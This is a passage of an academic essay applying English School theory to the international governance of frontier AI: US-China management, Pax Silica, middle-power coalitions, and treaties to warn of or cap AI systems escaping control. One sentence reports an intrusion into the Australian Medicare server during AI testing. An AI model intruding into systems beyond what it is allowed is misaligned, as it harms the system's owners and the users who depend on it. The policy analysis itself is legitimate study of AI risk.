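China does better than the United States at not flaunting its rank. Its leaders have long rejected the idea of a "G2" that runs the world, and Premier Wen Jiabao told President Obama so in 2009. Trump used the label enthusiastically before meeting Xi in October 2025. On AI, Chinese officials speak of governance centred on the United Nations, where every state has a vote. China gives up little by being modest, because it is behind in AI and would probably gain from rules that slowed the leader.

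Both governments have engaged in disorderly conduct. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026, and China regularly sends warships and aircraft around Taiwan. In AI, the clearest case is OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare server. A government that accepted special responsibility for AI would have set rules for such tests and answered for the result.

Developing countries mainly want access to AI, and China has more to offer them than the United States does because its companies give away models close to the frontier. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration on wider access but rejects global governance of AI. But China's approach conflicts with the safety bargain, since a state cannot restrict dangerous models while its companies publish ever more capable ones.

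Both governments cooperate with secondary powers on AI, but neither has offered them a part in the main talks.

The best evidence of restraint is what the two governments said about human control of AI after their leaders met in Shenzhen. *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* provides a useful test for such statements by asking who is responsible, to whom, for what and why. The two governments would be responsible, apparently only to each other. Bessent left it unclear which military decisions would require human involvement, and he justified the wider AI talks by citing the risks that the two countries share. These statements create no obligations to third countries and do not require any laboratory to hold back.

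The usual debate about whether China is responsible is little help in judging its conduct on AI. *China's Rise and "Responsibility" in the 21st Century* finds that some people call China responsible when it upholds existing rules and others when it challenges unfair ones, but that both end up measuring responsibility by compliance with rules. Frontier AI has hardly any international rules, so responsibility would have to mean accepting a disadvantage that no rule yet requires, such as delaying a powerful model until foreign experts had examined it. The United States can do more of this because it leads in AI, but in its public statements in 2026 it mostly promised the opposite. Both governments fall short of Bull's conditions, and Washington falls further short because more depends on what it does.

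### The danger of a condominium

Even if both governments improved and reached a serious agreement, other countries would have reason to fear it. Martin Wight, in a passage that Bisley quotes, thought that great powers are no more restrained than small ones but "wish to monopolize the right to create international conflict". An AI condominium could give two states a similar monopoly over the technology, which they could defend on grounds of safety. Astrov, drawing on Ian Clark, a later member of the English School, argues that if only the great powers have to consent to their own directorate, they come close to being a sovereign over everybody else. That would bring back many of the dangers of a world government, and the great powers would not even claim to represent the world.

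The firms would also gain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba could probably get licences at once. A French company such as Mistral would need approval from two foreign governments, each with national champions to protect. With no new competitors and no open models above the line, the licensed firms could raise their prices and would have a motive to lobby for a line just beyond their rivals' reach. The line might still be in the right place, but other governments could not easily tell. They would have better reason to trust the system if an independent body with members from many countries set and published the standards, and any company that met them could get a licence.

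Bisley goes further and considers management by great powers outdated. He argues that the conditions that let it work in the nineteenth century disappeared more than a hundred years ago, and doubts that any small group of states can manage a world with so many people, connections and threats. This is convincing for climate change, where emissions come from almost everywhere, but less so for frontier AI, which for now depends on a few companies and a short supply chain. Two governments could restrain most frontier AI development if they wanted to. But their advantage will shrink as better methods reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model, so a bargain based on their strength in 2026 might not last long.

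Great-power management may also adapt. *Great power management in international society* (2016), which Barry Buzan co-wrote, treats it as a practice whose functions have changed since the eighteenth century and now extend beyond traditional military security. The paper also stresses that the practice requires legitimacy. A power seeking legitimacy in managing AI risk could start by providing services that other states value, such as warning them about flaws its models had found in their hospitals' software.

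### Could middle powers act together?

Middle powers are states with enough wealth or skill to matter in AI but not enough to lead, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and the Netherlands. *International relations theory in a post-great power world* (2025) suggests that the "global rest" may be the real rising power, rather than China or the United States, and may seek an order beyond great-power politics. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a more practical case at Davos in January 2026, urging middle powers to act together. He said that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the largest cloud companies. The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models is a similar step.

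In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers start without the two leaders, agreeing among themselves to ban artificial superintelligence and using trade restrictions to press other states to join. As more countries joined, staying out would become more expensive, until even a superpower might prefer to join.

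Middle powers do have leverage over the supply of AI chips. German optics go into the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea supplies most of the fast memory that AI chips need. But the Dutch machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a say over their export. Most of these countries rely on the United States for defence, and would hesitate to use their leverage against it. Restrictions that hurt American firms might help Chinese ones, or the reverse, unless the coalition could hurt both equally. Training their own frontier models would make middle powers less dependent, but would add another competitor to the race.

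The nuclear record suggests that such a coalition could do little alone. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

Defenders of great-power management can reply that states have seldom achieved equality before establishing order. The settlements of 1815 and 1945 were unfair to smaller states, but most of those states were still better off than they would have been with another general war. If a severe loss of control over AI is a real possibility in the next few years, an unequal agreement between the United States and China would be better than an equal one that came too late. This argument is sound, but it justifies an unequal agreement only if the agreement actually restrains the two powers.

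Smaller states can also change a bargain that others began. The American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico, India, Sweden and others objected, and by January 1968 the two superpowers had put a commitment on disarmament in the body of the treaty, as Article VI. They made this concession because they needed other states to sign. Washington and Beijing would similarly need other countries' help to inspect data centres and stop chip smuggling. In return, middle powers could ask for inspections inside American and Chinese laboratories, and for an agreement that expires after a few years unless they vote to renew it.

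## Would United States leadership in AI be a legitimate hegemony?

If the United States and China cannot manage AI risk together, the United States might try to do it alone, as a leader that other states accept. Its leadership is already partly legitimate, since about 25 governments had joined its coalition on the AI supply chain by August 2026. But they have accepted it mainly as a supplier and as an organiser of competition with China, and have not given it authority over the risks of frontier AI. Most of what they agreed to was meant to bring more AI sooner, so the United States would have little reason to slow development if it honoured those agreements.

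### Having the most power and being accepted as leader

In *World Order and Hegemony as an Institution of International Society*, a lecture he gave in Ankara in 2008, Clark distinguished primacy from hegemony, which scholars often conflate. Primacy is a distribution of power in which one state has much more than any other. The United States had primacy at the time, with about a quarter of the world's economic activity and half of its military spending. Hegemony is "a status bestowed by others" in return for special responsibilities, so a state cannot make itself a hegemon, even though it can win primacy by its own efforts.

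Ian Clark thought that problems such as climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons had to be addressed before power became more evenly distributed, so other states should find a way to put American resources to common use. The same reasoning applies to AI, which may become dangerous long before anyone catches up with the American laboratories. Clark was not celebrating American power, and he did not think the United States was a hegemon in his sense when he spoke.

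Bull used the same words differently, and what Clark calls hegemony is much closer to what Bull called primacy. In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull described three ways in which a great power may treat its weaker neighbours. Dominance is the habitual use of force against them. Primacy is influence without force or threats, as the United States had in NATO. Hegemony lies in between, where the great power uses force only when it thinks it has to, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. The United States withdrew its troops from France after France left NATO's military command in 1966, whereas the Soviet Union sent tanks into Budapest when Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956.

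### Three historical forms

In *Hegemony in International Society*, Clark (2011) tested the idea on three cases. One of them, the Concert of Europe, which he dates from 1815 to 1914, was a collective hegemony. A few great powers claimed the right to settle questions that affected the peace, and each accepted that the others had the same right. When the Belgians rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830, for example, the five powers met in London, recognised Belgium as independent and declared it neutral, although the Dutch king did not accept the settlement until 1839.

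Britain's hegemony over the same century was singular. Its navy hunted slave ships and pirates and made sea charts that sailors of all countries could use, and from the 1840s Britain opened its markets even to rivals. It led in trade, finance and naval power, but on the European continent it was one great power among several, which probably made its lead easier for the others to accept.

The American case, from 1945 to 1971, was coalitional, in that the United States led Western Europe and Japan rather than the world. It paid for European recovery, guaranteed its allies' security and promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price. The allies wanted all this and often asked for it. In August 1971 President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports without consulting the allies. The United States was still by far the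 strongest state in the coalition, but it had shown that it would change the terms alone when they became expensive.

### Can one state's lead be an institution?

Bull left hegemony off his list of institutions because he thought international society depended on a balance of power. Buzan explains in his review *Hegemony in International Society by Ian Clark* (2012) that most of the early English School thought a state with primacy could dictate to the others and so turn their society into an empire. They saw hegemony as the opposite of international society, so it could hardly be one of its institutions.

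Clark replied in two 2009 articles, "Bringing Hegemony Back In" and "Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony". Bull had accepted that great powers may hold special rights as long as other states recognise those rights. Clark saw no reason in principle why one state could not hold a privileged position by consent if several could. He also thought it no stranger to count hegemony as an institution than to count war, which can also destroy the society that uses it.

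The analogy with the great powers is good but incomplete. Several great powers help to check one another, but only its followers can check a single leader, and only if they can manage without it. Hegemony is therefore compatible with Bull's theory as long as the followers can refuse the leader's demands, which is also the test for a balance of power that he took from Vattel. The comparison with war proves less. Bull counted war as an institution because of its uses, so a defender of hegemony must also show that hegemony is useful.

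Buzan was largely persuaded, though he thought that Clark's categories became hard to grasp as they multiplied, and he found no clear overview of the American position after 1971. Two further objections follow from his own work. Buzan expects a primary institution to be durable, but Clark's American case lasted only 26 years. Buzan also argued in his lecture *A World Order Without Superpowers* (2011) that superpowers arose from the huge inequality between the West and the rest of the world that developed in the nineteenth century. If so, hegemony by one state may belong to a passing period.

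Adding hegemony to Bull's list of institutions also involves some double counting. Loke acknowledges in *The United States, China, and the Politics of Hegemonic Ordering* that collective hegemony is difficult to distinguish from great-power management. Only the singular and coalitional forms clearly add to the list, by providing a leader that can act without first getting a rival's agreement. Such a leader would be valuable in AI, where the United States and China have been slow to agree and have agreed on little.

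### Who accepts American leadership?

According to Loke, a leading state seldom wins endorsement from the whole of international society. It finds a smaller constituency, and even there responses range from endorsement to acquiescence to resistance. Judging whether United States leadership in AI is legitimate therefore requires asking who the followers are and what they have agreed to.

The Trump administration set out its aims in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan proposes to export complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join what it calls America's AI alliance. It also objects to international bodies that favour burdensome regulation or fall under Chinese influence.

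The alliance took shape in December 2025 as Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains that AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips. The name invites comparison with Clark's cases, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* places it after the Pax Romana, the Pax Britannica and the Pax Americana. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, counts seven signatories at the start (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 by August 2026. Another 2026 text, on the opportunities of AI, had 35 signatories.

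That is quick growth for a diplomatic project, and some of the new members do not simply follow Washington. When India joined in February, it rejected "weaponised dependency", according to New Kerala's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration*. The phrase most obviously fits China's restrictions on rare-earth exports, but a country that relies on American chips could later apply it to the United States too. Some observers called the group a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and India evidently preferred to be inside it.

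The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives as reasons better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business. Five months earlier, Trump had threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland, but he then backed down. We cannot tell from the signature whether the Commission signed because it shares American aims or because Europe has no other source of the best chips.

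Even a generous count of Pax Silica's members leaves out most of the world's states. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers it the best available group of its kind, but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent, since it omits countries as important as Canada and Mexico. In Clark's terms, this is at most a coalitional hegemony. A severe loss of control over AI would also affect states outside the coalition, so its 25 governments cannot consent to that risk on their behalf.

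### Is the leader supplying public goods?

Economists call something a public good if one country can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. The charts that British sailors made came close to being public goods. American chips are nearly the opposite, because a chip in Abu Dhabi is not available in Warsaw and the US government can refuse to license its sale.

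The terms of access to advanced American chips have changed often. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips almost freely, adversaries could not buy them, and the large group in between, which included Poland, faced a cap. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it, and began bargaining with countries one at a time. The United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to align its security rules with American ones. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to the Emirati company G42.

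The American AI Exports Program, which is to sell the packages described in the Action Plan, follows the same commercial logic. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* quotes Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, describing the program as an effort "to share the benefits of American AI technologies with partners around the world". In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, asks for more provisions to protect American business. These aims are not shameful, and the buyers get something they want. But a supplier that charges for its goods and can withhold them is running a business, and has not yet taken on the special responsibilities that Clark had in mind.

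Dependence on American suppliers also worries their customers. In May 2025, AP reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court, but the court decided later that year to move to a German alternative. A hospital or ministry that relies on a closed American model could lose access in a similar way, since it has no copy of the model.

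The United States provides some public goods in AI. Its testing institute has found security flaws that companies then fixed for all their users, and some American firms release open-weight models. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspectors. If it worked, that system would be an important public good. Trustworthy information about the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, would matter most for loss of control, but Washington has offered the world very little of it.

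### How free is the consent?

Clark judges whether a hegemony is legitimate by the four conditions Bull set for the great powers. The United States does best on the last condition, bringing in secondary powers. On 15 November 2026 it and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which drew a Chinese complaint about "small circles". Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The signatories agreed to set up working groups and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies. No member of the European Union signed, but that may mean little because the event was a retreat for the initiative's founders.

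The chip rule that the Commerce Department issued the next day added licensing requirements for sales to Singapore. Singapore had agreed in general that governments may control sensitive technology, but that is different from agreeing to be subject to those controls. The rule was a smaller version of what Nixon did in 1971. Washington also hardly met Clark's condition that a leader follow its own rules when it approved the sale of H200 chips to China after spending years persuading the Dutch and Japanese to withhold chipmaking equipment from the country.

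If partners supply China with what the United States withholds, the Action Plan openly recommends tariffs and the extension of American export law to foreign-made products. A government that cooperates because it fears these measures is acquiescing, and its signature should count for less as evidence of legitimacy. Clark's first condition also requires a hegemon to be discreet about its special position, and Washington is not. In June 2026 a Senate committee held a hearing whose title referred to promoting "American Dominance" (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). Committees choose such titles for domestic voters, but foreign governments can read them too.

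The remaining condition is just change, which for most developing countries means access to AI and a say in the rules. The United States offers these countries AI products but, because it rejects global governance of AI, hardly any say.

Clark added that acceptance by governments is no longer enough, because the institutions of international society are now accountable to public opinion as well. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The answers may well reflect views of Trump or Xi rather than of AI, and more than half of the countries were rich. Still, the result is awkward for the United States, which has most of the frontier AI developers, because more people trusted the European Union, which has few.

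### China's rival offer

Three days after the Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries develop AI. That November, Xi pressed the idea at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea, after Trump had left early, and said that AI should be a public good for the international community.

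China rejects the word hegemony, which in Chinese political language is an accusation and normally means rule by force. Loke points out that China clearly does seek regional leadership in the consensual sense. By Clark's tests, China's offer on AI is in some ways better than the American one. An open-weight model is much closer to a public good than a licensed chip is, since nobody can take it back and any number of countries can use it. China also offers developing countries a voice. More than 140 states co-sponsored its 2024 General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, though a government gives up nothing by sponsoring a resolution.

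China's offer has serious weaknesses. The country cannot yet supply chips as good as Nvidia's, and its models avoid subjects that the Communist Party forbids. It also uses trade to coerce other countries. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with Trump. An organisation in Shanghai would have to show that it could criticise a Chinese developer before other governments could trust it with AI safety.

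Many states would rather not choose between the United States and China. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a language model for Southeast Asia built on Alibaba's Qwen, and in December Singapore was among the first to sign Pax Silica. This fits Loke's forecast for East Asia, in which Washington and Beijing lead overlapping coalitions and cooperate on a few shared interests. The overlap is also healthy from Bull's point of view, because a follower with a second supplier can refuse the first.

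American leadership in AI is therefore legitimate within limits. A coalition accepts that leadership in securing supply chains and spreading American technology, though some members do so partly because they depend on the United States. Outside that coalition, and on the question of which dangers are acceptable, the United States has primacy but not hegemony, because other states have not accepted its leadership.

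### Would a legitimate leader slow down?

Greater legitimacy would not necessarily make AI safer, because followers accept a leader for particular purposes. The MLex report *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the June declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In the text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". Helberg promised "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", according to New India Abroad. If Washington restricted its own laboratories, some signatories could fairly complain that it was not delivering what they had joined for. Hegemony accepted on these terms would be a turned institution, one that drives the development it might have restrained.

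Consent within the coalition also does nothing to ease the rivalry with China. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica's purpose as competing with China on AI supply chains. Having 25 partners will not make American officials who fear losing to China any less afraid of it.

The best argument for United States leadership is that a leader whom others trust could organise restraint quickly. Frontier developers can't do without suppliers in Japan, South Korea and other partner countries. If the United States accepted inspection itself and asked its partners to sell only to data centres that did the same, the coalition could impose a limit that might take ten years to negotiate in a treaty among 190 states. Clark's case for hegemony rests on this ability to mobilise others for urgent common tasks.

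Some people who build the technology want Washington to lead in this way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automated research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for a pause, but their request treats the United States as the natural leader of that effort.

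The wider public might accept slower progress too. In the same Pew survey, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Governments that agreed to faster AI progress may want it more than their voters do.

The working groups proposed at San Francisco do not yet reflect these worries. Tulsa Today reports that they would cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in important sectors, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and "SI security and resilience". The last group could take up the employees' request if Washington wanted it to. All ten signatories except Qatar had already agreed in Seoul in 2024 to work together to identify the severe risks of frontier AI.

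## Do states need shared values to restrain AI, or only rules of coexistence?

States that share few values could still agree to warn one another about AI systems that escape control, because each would want the warning for its own reasons. They would need to share much more to cap AI development and punish whoever exceeded the cap. Intrusive inspection lies between the two. Rivals have accepted it before without agreeing about justice, but each kept the right to decide how to respond to a violation.

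Members of the English School have argued since the 1960s about how much states can agree on. Pluralists think states can agree only on rules of coexistence, while solidarists think they can also agree on shared values and enforce them.

### Grotius and Oppenheim

Bull introduced the distinction in "The Grotian Conception of International Society" (1966), where he compared the jurists Hugo Grotius and Lassa Oppenheim. Grotius published his main work on war in 1625, during the Thirty Years War, and Oppenheim wrote a standard textbook of international law in the decade before the First World War. *Re-evaluating the Contribution and Legacy of Hedley Bull* (Maione de Souza, 2008) sets out their three disagreements. Grotius allowed war only for a just cause, such as self-defence or enforcing the law, whereas Oppenheim treated going to war as a sovereign right. Grotius derived law partly from human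 nature, so a rule could bind a state that had never accepted it, while Oppenheim based law on states' consent. Grotius also regarded individuals as the ultimate members of international society, but Oppenheim gave rights and duties only to states.

Grotius thought that states could recognise a wrong and join forces to punish it. Bull doubted that they had this much solidarity. He thought they could agree only on minimum purposes, above all to recognise one another's sovereignty and stay out of one another's affairs. He also thought it was dangerous to pretend otherwise, because if states proclaimed a right to intervene without agreeing when to use it, some would use "such a right as a pretext". A government might similarly wreck a rival's data centre to protect its own lead in AI while claiming to act for humanity.

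### Order and justice

In "Order vs Justice in International Society" (1971), reprinted in *Remembering Hedley*, Bull asked how well a society of states can satisfy three kinds of justice. It does best with justice between states, such as equal sovereignty. It does worse with justice for individuals, because governments that recognise one another's jurisdiction enter a "conspiracy of silence" about how each treats its own citizens. They break it selectively, when that suits the policy of some prominent group of states. It does worst with cosmopolitan justice, the good of the world as a whole, because nobody has the authority to say what that is. Bull scorned the "self-appointed spokesmen" of an endangered planet, who answer to no political process, and he would probably have said the same of AI executives who promise to benefit all humanity.

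Bull thought that states need some order before they can have justice of any kind, but he did not conclude that order should come first in every case. A strong order can survive a good deal of violence in the name of justice. Consensus matters most. When nearly all states, including the great powers, agree that something is wrong, they can act against it and even strengthen order by doing so. Bull's example was Britain's suppression of the slave trade. Without such agreement, a demand for justice reopens questions that states must leave closed to live together.

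In his 1983 Hagey lectures, Bull moved closer to the solidarists. According to Maione de Souza, he held that sovereign rights derive from the rules of the international community and are limited by them. He wanted states to seek as wide a consensus as possible and then act as "local agents of a world common good". He defined this good as the interest "not of states, but of the human species in maintaining itself". A severe loss of control over AI would threaten almost exactly this interest. But Bull added that people are right to be suspicious when states claim to act for everyone.

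Scholars disagree about how much Bull's views changed. Wheeler and Dunne, in *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will*, argue that he grew more aware of the limits of his own theory, and they consider him a solidarist on the whole because his ultimate moral standard was the well-being of individuals. *Bull's Political Vision* argues that *The Anarchical Society* already had room for the wider view, but that Bull chose not to develop it there. His hopes seem to have changed more than his assessment of the facts. In the early 1980s he still thought apartheid was one of the few moral questions on which states agreed, and he considered plans for humanitarian intervention premature.

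### Jackson, Wheeler and Buzan

Robert Jackson, a Canadian political theorist, made the fullest case for pluralism in *The Global Covenant* (2000). He argued that sovereignty and non-intervention have moral value because they let people with different ideas of a good life live by their own. He put peace between the great powers above the rescue of persecuted minorities, since a war between those powers would kill more people than any rescue could save. Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2016) note in *The English School in retrospect and prospect* that Jackson and James Mayall both opposed turning international society into an "enterprise" association. Members of such an association must pursue a common goal, rather than only follow common rules as drivers on a road do. A worldwide effort to slow AI would be an enterprise in this sense.

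Nicholas Wheeler argued in *Saving Strangers* (2000) that states had begun to accept humanitarian intervention as an exception to sovereignty. One of his cases shows the harm pluralism can permit. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. Most governments condemned the invasion, and the UN General Assembly let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. Wheeler proposed four tests for a legitimate intervention: the emergency must be extreme, and force must be a last resort, proportionate, and likely to save lives. A state with selfish motives could still pass if its motives and methods did not undermine the rescue. This matters for AI because hardly any government would restrain a rival's laboratories purely out of concern for humanity.

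Later events have favoured the pluralists. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's campaign ended with the fall of the Libyan government. Russia and China complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate, and then vetoed much weaker measures on Syria. They could plausibly say that NATO had used the protection of civilians as a pretext, which was the problem Bull had described.

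Buzan thinks pluralists and solidarists exaggerate their differences. He places their positions on one spectrum, from a thin set of shared values to a thick one. States at the thin end only coexist. Further along they cooperate on joint projects, and at the thick end they adopt similar institutions at home. He also separates solidarism among states, in which governments agree to do more together, from cosmopolitan solidarism, which starts from the rights of individuals. A cap on AI would require solidarism among states but not necessarily the cosmopolitan kind.

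Solidarism among states need not be liberal either. Wilson and colleagues report that Andrew Hurrell, another member of the school, cites the Holy Alliance, formed in 1815 by the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia, as a reactionary form of solidarism. Governments today could unite in the same way against AI tools that help their critics.

### Two model agreements

Two hypothetical treaties would sit near opposite ends of Buzan's spectrum. The first would require each state to warn the others as soon as it learned that an AI system on its territory was acting outside its developer's control and might affect them. This would go beyond the channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026, because the duty would be binding and owed to every member. The second would cap the size of training runs, admit inspectors and penalise violators.

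| | Pluralist: a duty to warn | Solidarist: a cap with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| What members must share | an interest in not being surprised, and a definition of the event | a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and trust in whoever enforces the cap |
| Sovereignty they give up | the right to keep an accident secret | control over their own AI industry, the secrecy of their laboratories, and the right to judge their own compliance |
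| How it fails | a government stays silent, learns too late, or warns others who can do nothing | a strong state refuses to obey, or uses enforcement against its rivals |

A duty to warn is hard to sustain if states expect to be punished for warning. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, governments must report a possible international health emergency to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing it. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting variants. A government that expected sanctions or a collapse in its AI companies' share prices might delay a warning about AI. States that accept the duty would therefore also have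 to promise not to penalise honest reports, which would take them a little way beyond rules of coexistence.

The cap depends on values even if everyone agrees about the facts. Let p be the probability that another year of unrestricted development causes a catastrophe, D the harm from the catastrophe, and B the benefits a government would lose by accepting the cap. If the cap removes the danger, a government that cares only about the average outcome will want it when

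pD > B, that is, when p > B/D.

Suppose a rich country considers the catastrophe a hundred times as bad as the lost benefits. It will want the cap if p is above 1 per cent. A poorer country that hopes AI will make up for its shortage of doctors and teachers may value the benefits more, and consider the catastrophe only twenty times as bad. It will want the cap only if p is above 5 per cent. If both put p at 3 per cent, they will disagree about the cap although they agree about the danger, and both would still want to be warned.

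### Which risk needs which agreement?

Loss of control over AI threatens every state, whatever its ideology. Bull thought states could form a society without a common culture because the practical need to coexist was enough, and a treaty requiring states to warn each other when they lose control of an AI system would need little more than that. The main obstacle is that governments want to receive warnings more than they want to give them. A government that thinks it can quietly regain control will be tempted to say nothing. But it can expect candour from others in future only if it is candid itself, so self-interest may be enough to sustain the treaty, although the treaty would not restrain AI development.

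Repression is the opposite case, because a pluralist agreement treats what a government does to its own citizens as that government's business, and so protects the offender. Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used a computer system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out people for investigation. In October 2022, in an example of the conspiracy of silence, the United Nations Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even debating a report by the UN's own human rights office on abuses there.

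Solidarists have no quick remedy for repression that uses AI. If Washington refused to exchange warnings about AI accidents until China ended its surveillance, it would probably get neither the warnings nor an end to the surveillance. Governments that care about repression can do more by refusing to sell the equipment for it and by binding themselves to a common standard, as the parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention do. Pluralists should acknowledge that these measures do not make the people of Xinjiang safer from their own government.

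**Misuse by private groups** falls between the two. No government wants private groups to attack it with engineered diseases, so all have an interest in stopping them. But governments disagree about who counts as a terrorist, and their negotiations on a general convention against terrorism have been stuck for more than twenty years. Some also tolerate criminal hackers who attack only foreigners.

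States have made more progress in restricting specific weapons than in agreeing on what counts as terrorism. In 2004 the Security Council required every state to write and enforce its own laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. A similar rule for AI could require states to make developers prevent their systems from helping people build biological weapons, and states would not need to define terrorism first. A broader agreement would risk enabling repression. The General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and human rights groups warned that its rules on sharing electronic evidence could help governments pursue dissidents abroad.

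### When coexistence requires inspectors

Pluralists face a difficult case if states want only to survive one another's AI but can't do so without inspecting one another's data centres. The inspections would look solidarist even though the states' motive would be pluralist.

In 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors then spent thirteen years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The two governments did not share a view of justice when they signed. Their treaty was what Bull had called "the striking of a bargain" in a passage on arms control quoted in *Remembering Hedley*.

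So intrusive inspection does not by itself require solidarism. The more demanding part of the solidarist treaty is collective punishment, which the missile treaty did not include. If one side cheated, the other could withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. But withdrawal would come too late if one violation could produce an AI system that nobody could control. Members would have to be able to stop a training run in progress, so even a pluralist agreement would begin to need solidarist enforcement.

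A pluralist can reply that no enforcer could safely stop the United States or China. Penalties strong enough to deter a nuclear power might start a war, and a dispute over them might destroy the warning system. Jackson's ranking of great-power peace above other goods is persuasive, because a war would also push both sides to speed up their AI programmes. On this view, states should accept whatever agreement they can reach and add inspections as rivals find them useful.

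A solidarist can answer that non-intervention was meant for matters that mainly concern one state. Training a system that could escape control is not such a matter, even if it happens entirely in California. Bull's ranking of goals supports this answer, since he put the survival of the society of states above the independence of any member. A pluralist who accepts that ranking and believes that severe loss of control is likely can't consistently use sovereignty as a reason to keep inspectors out. The solidarist is therefore right that states may demand inspections of one another, though the pluralist is probably right that there are limits to what they can enforce on the strongest states.

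### Whose values?

Formerly colonised states object for a different reason, which is that shared values have often meant the values of powerful states. Basu Mellish (2026), in *An English School Analysis of Colonialism, Decolonization*, describes how the colonial order used a "standard of civilization" to deny colonised peoples recognition as equals. Their new governments later used the United Nations to write a different rule, General Assembly Resolution 1514 of 1960, which rejected poor political, economic, social or educational preparation as a pretext for delaying independence. Basu Mellish argues that the resolution helped establish a new understanding of sovereignty. Basu Mellish also says that many of these states at first saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a kind of "unequal treaty", the term for the treaties that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century.

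A standard for safe AI development could work in the same way. The countries that wrote it would already meet it, and they would decide which dangers counted and when other countries were ready. A government in Nairobi or Dhaka might fear permanent dependence on foreign AI more than loss of control over AI, yet a treaty written in Washington and Beijing would penalise only actions that contribute to loss of control. Milder pressures of this kind already exist. An article for E-International Relations lists conditions on development aid and on joining international organisations among the pressures that make states more alike.

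Bull took such complaints seriously in his last years. He described a "revolt against the West" with five aims: equal sovereignty, independence from empire, racial equality, economic justice and cultural freedom. He thought international society had to meet some of these demands to give poorer countries a stake in international order. But *Bull's Political Vision* summarises an argument by a contributor, Pasha, that Bull's account of these demands did not adequately capture the legacy of empire.

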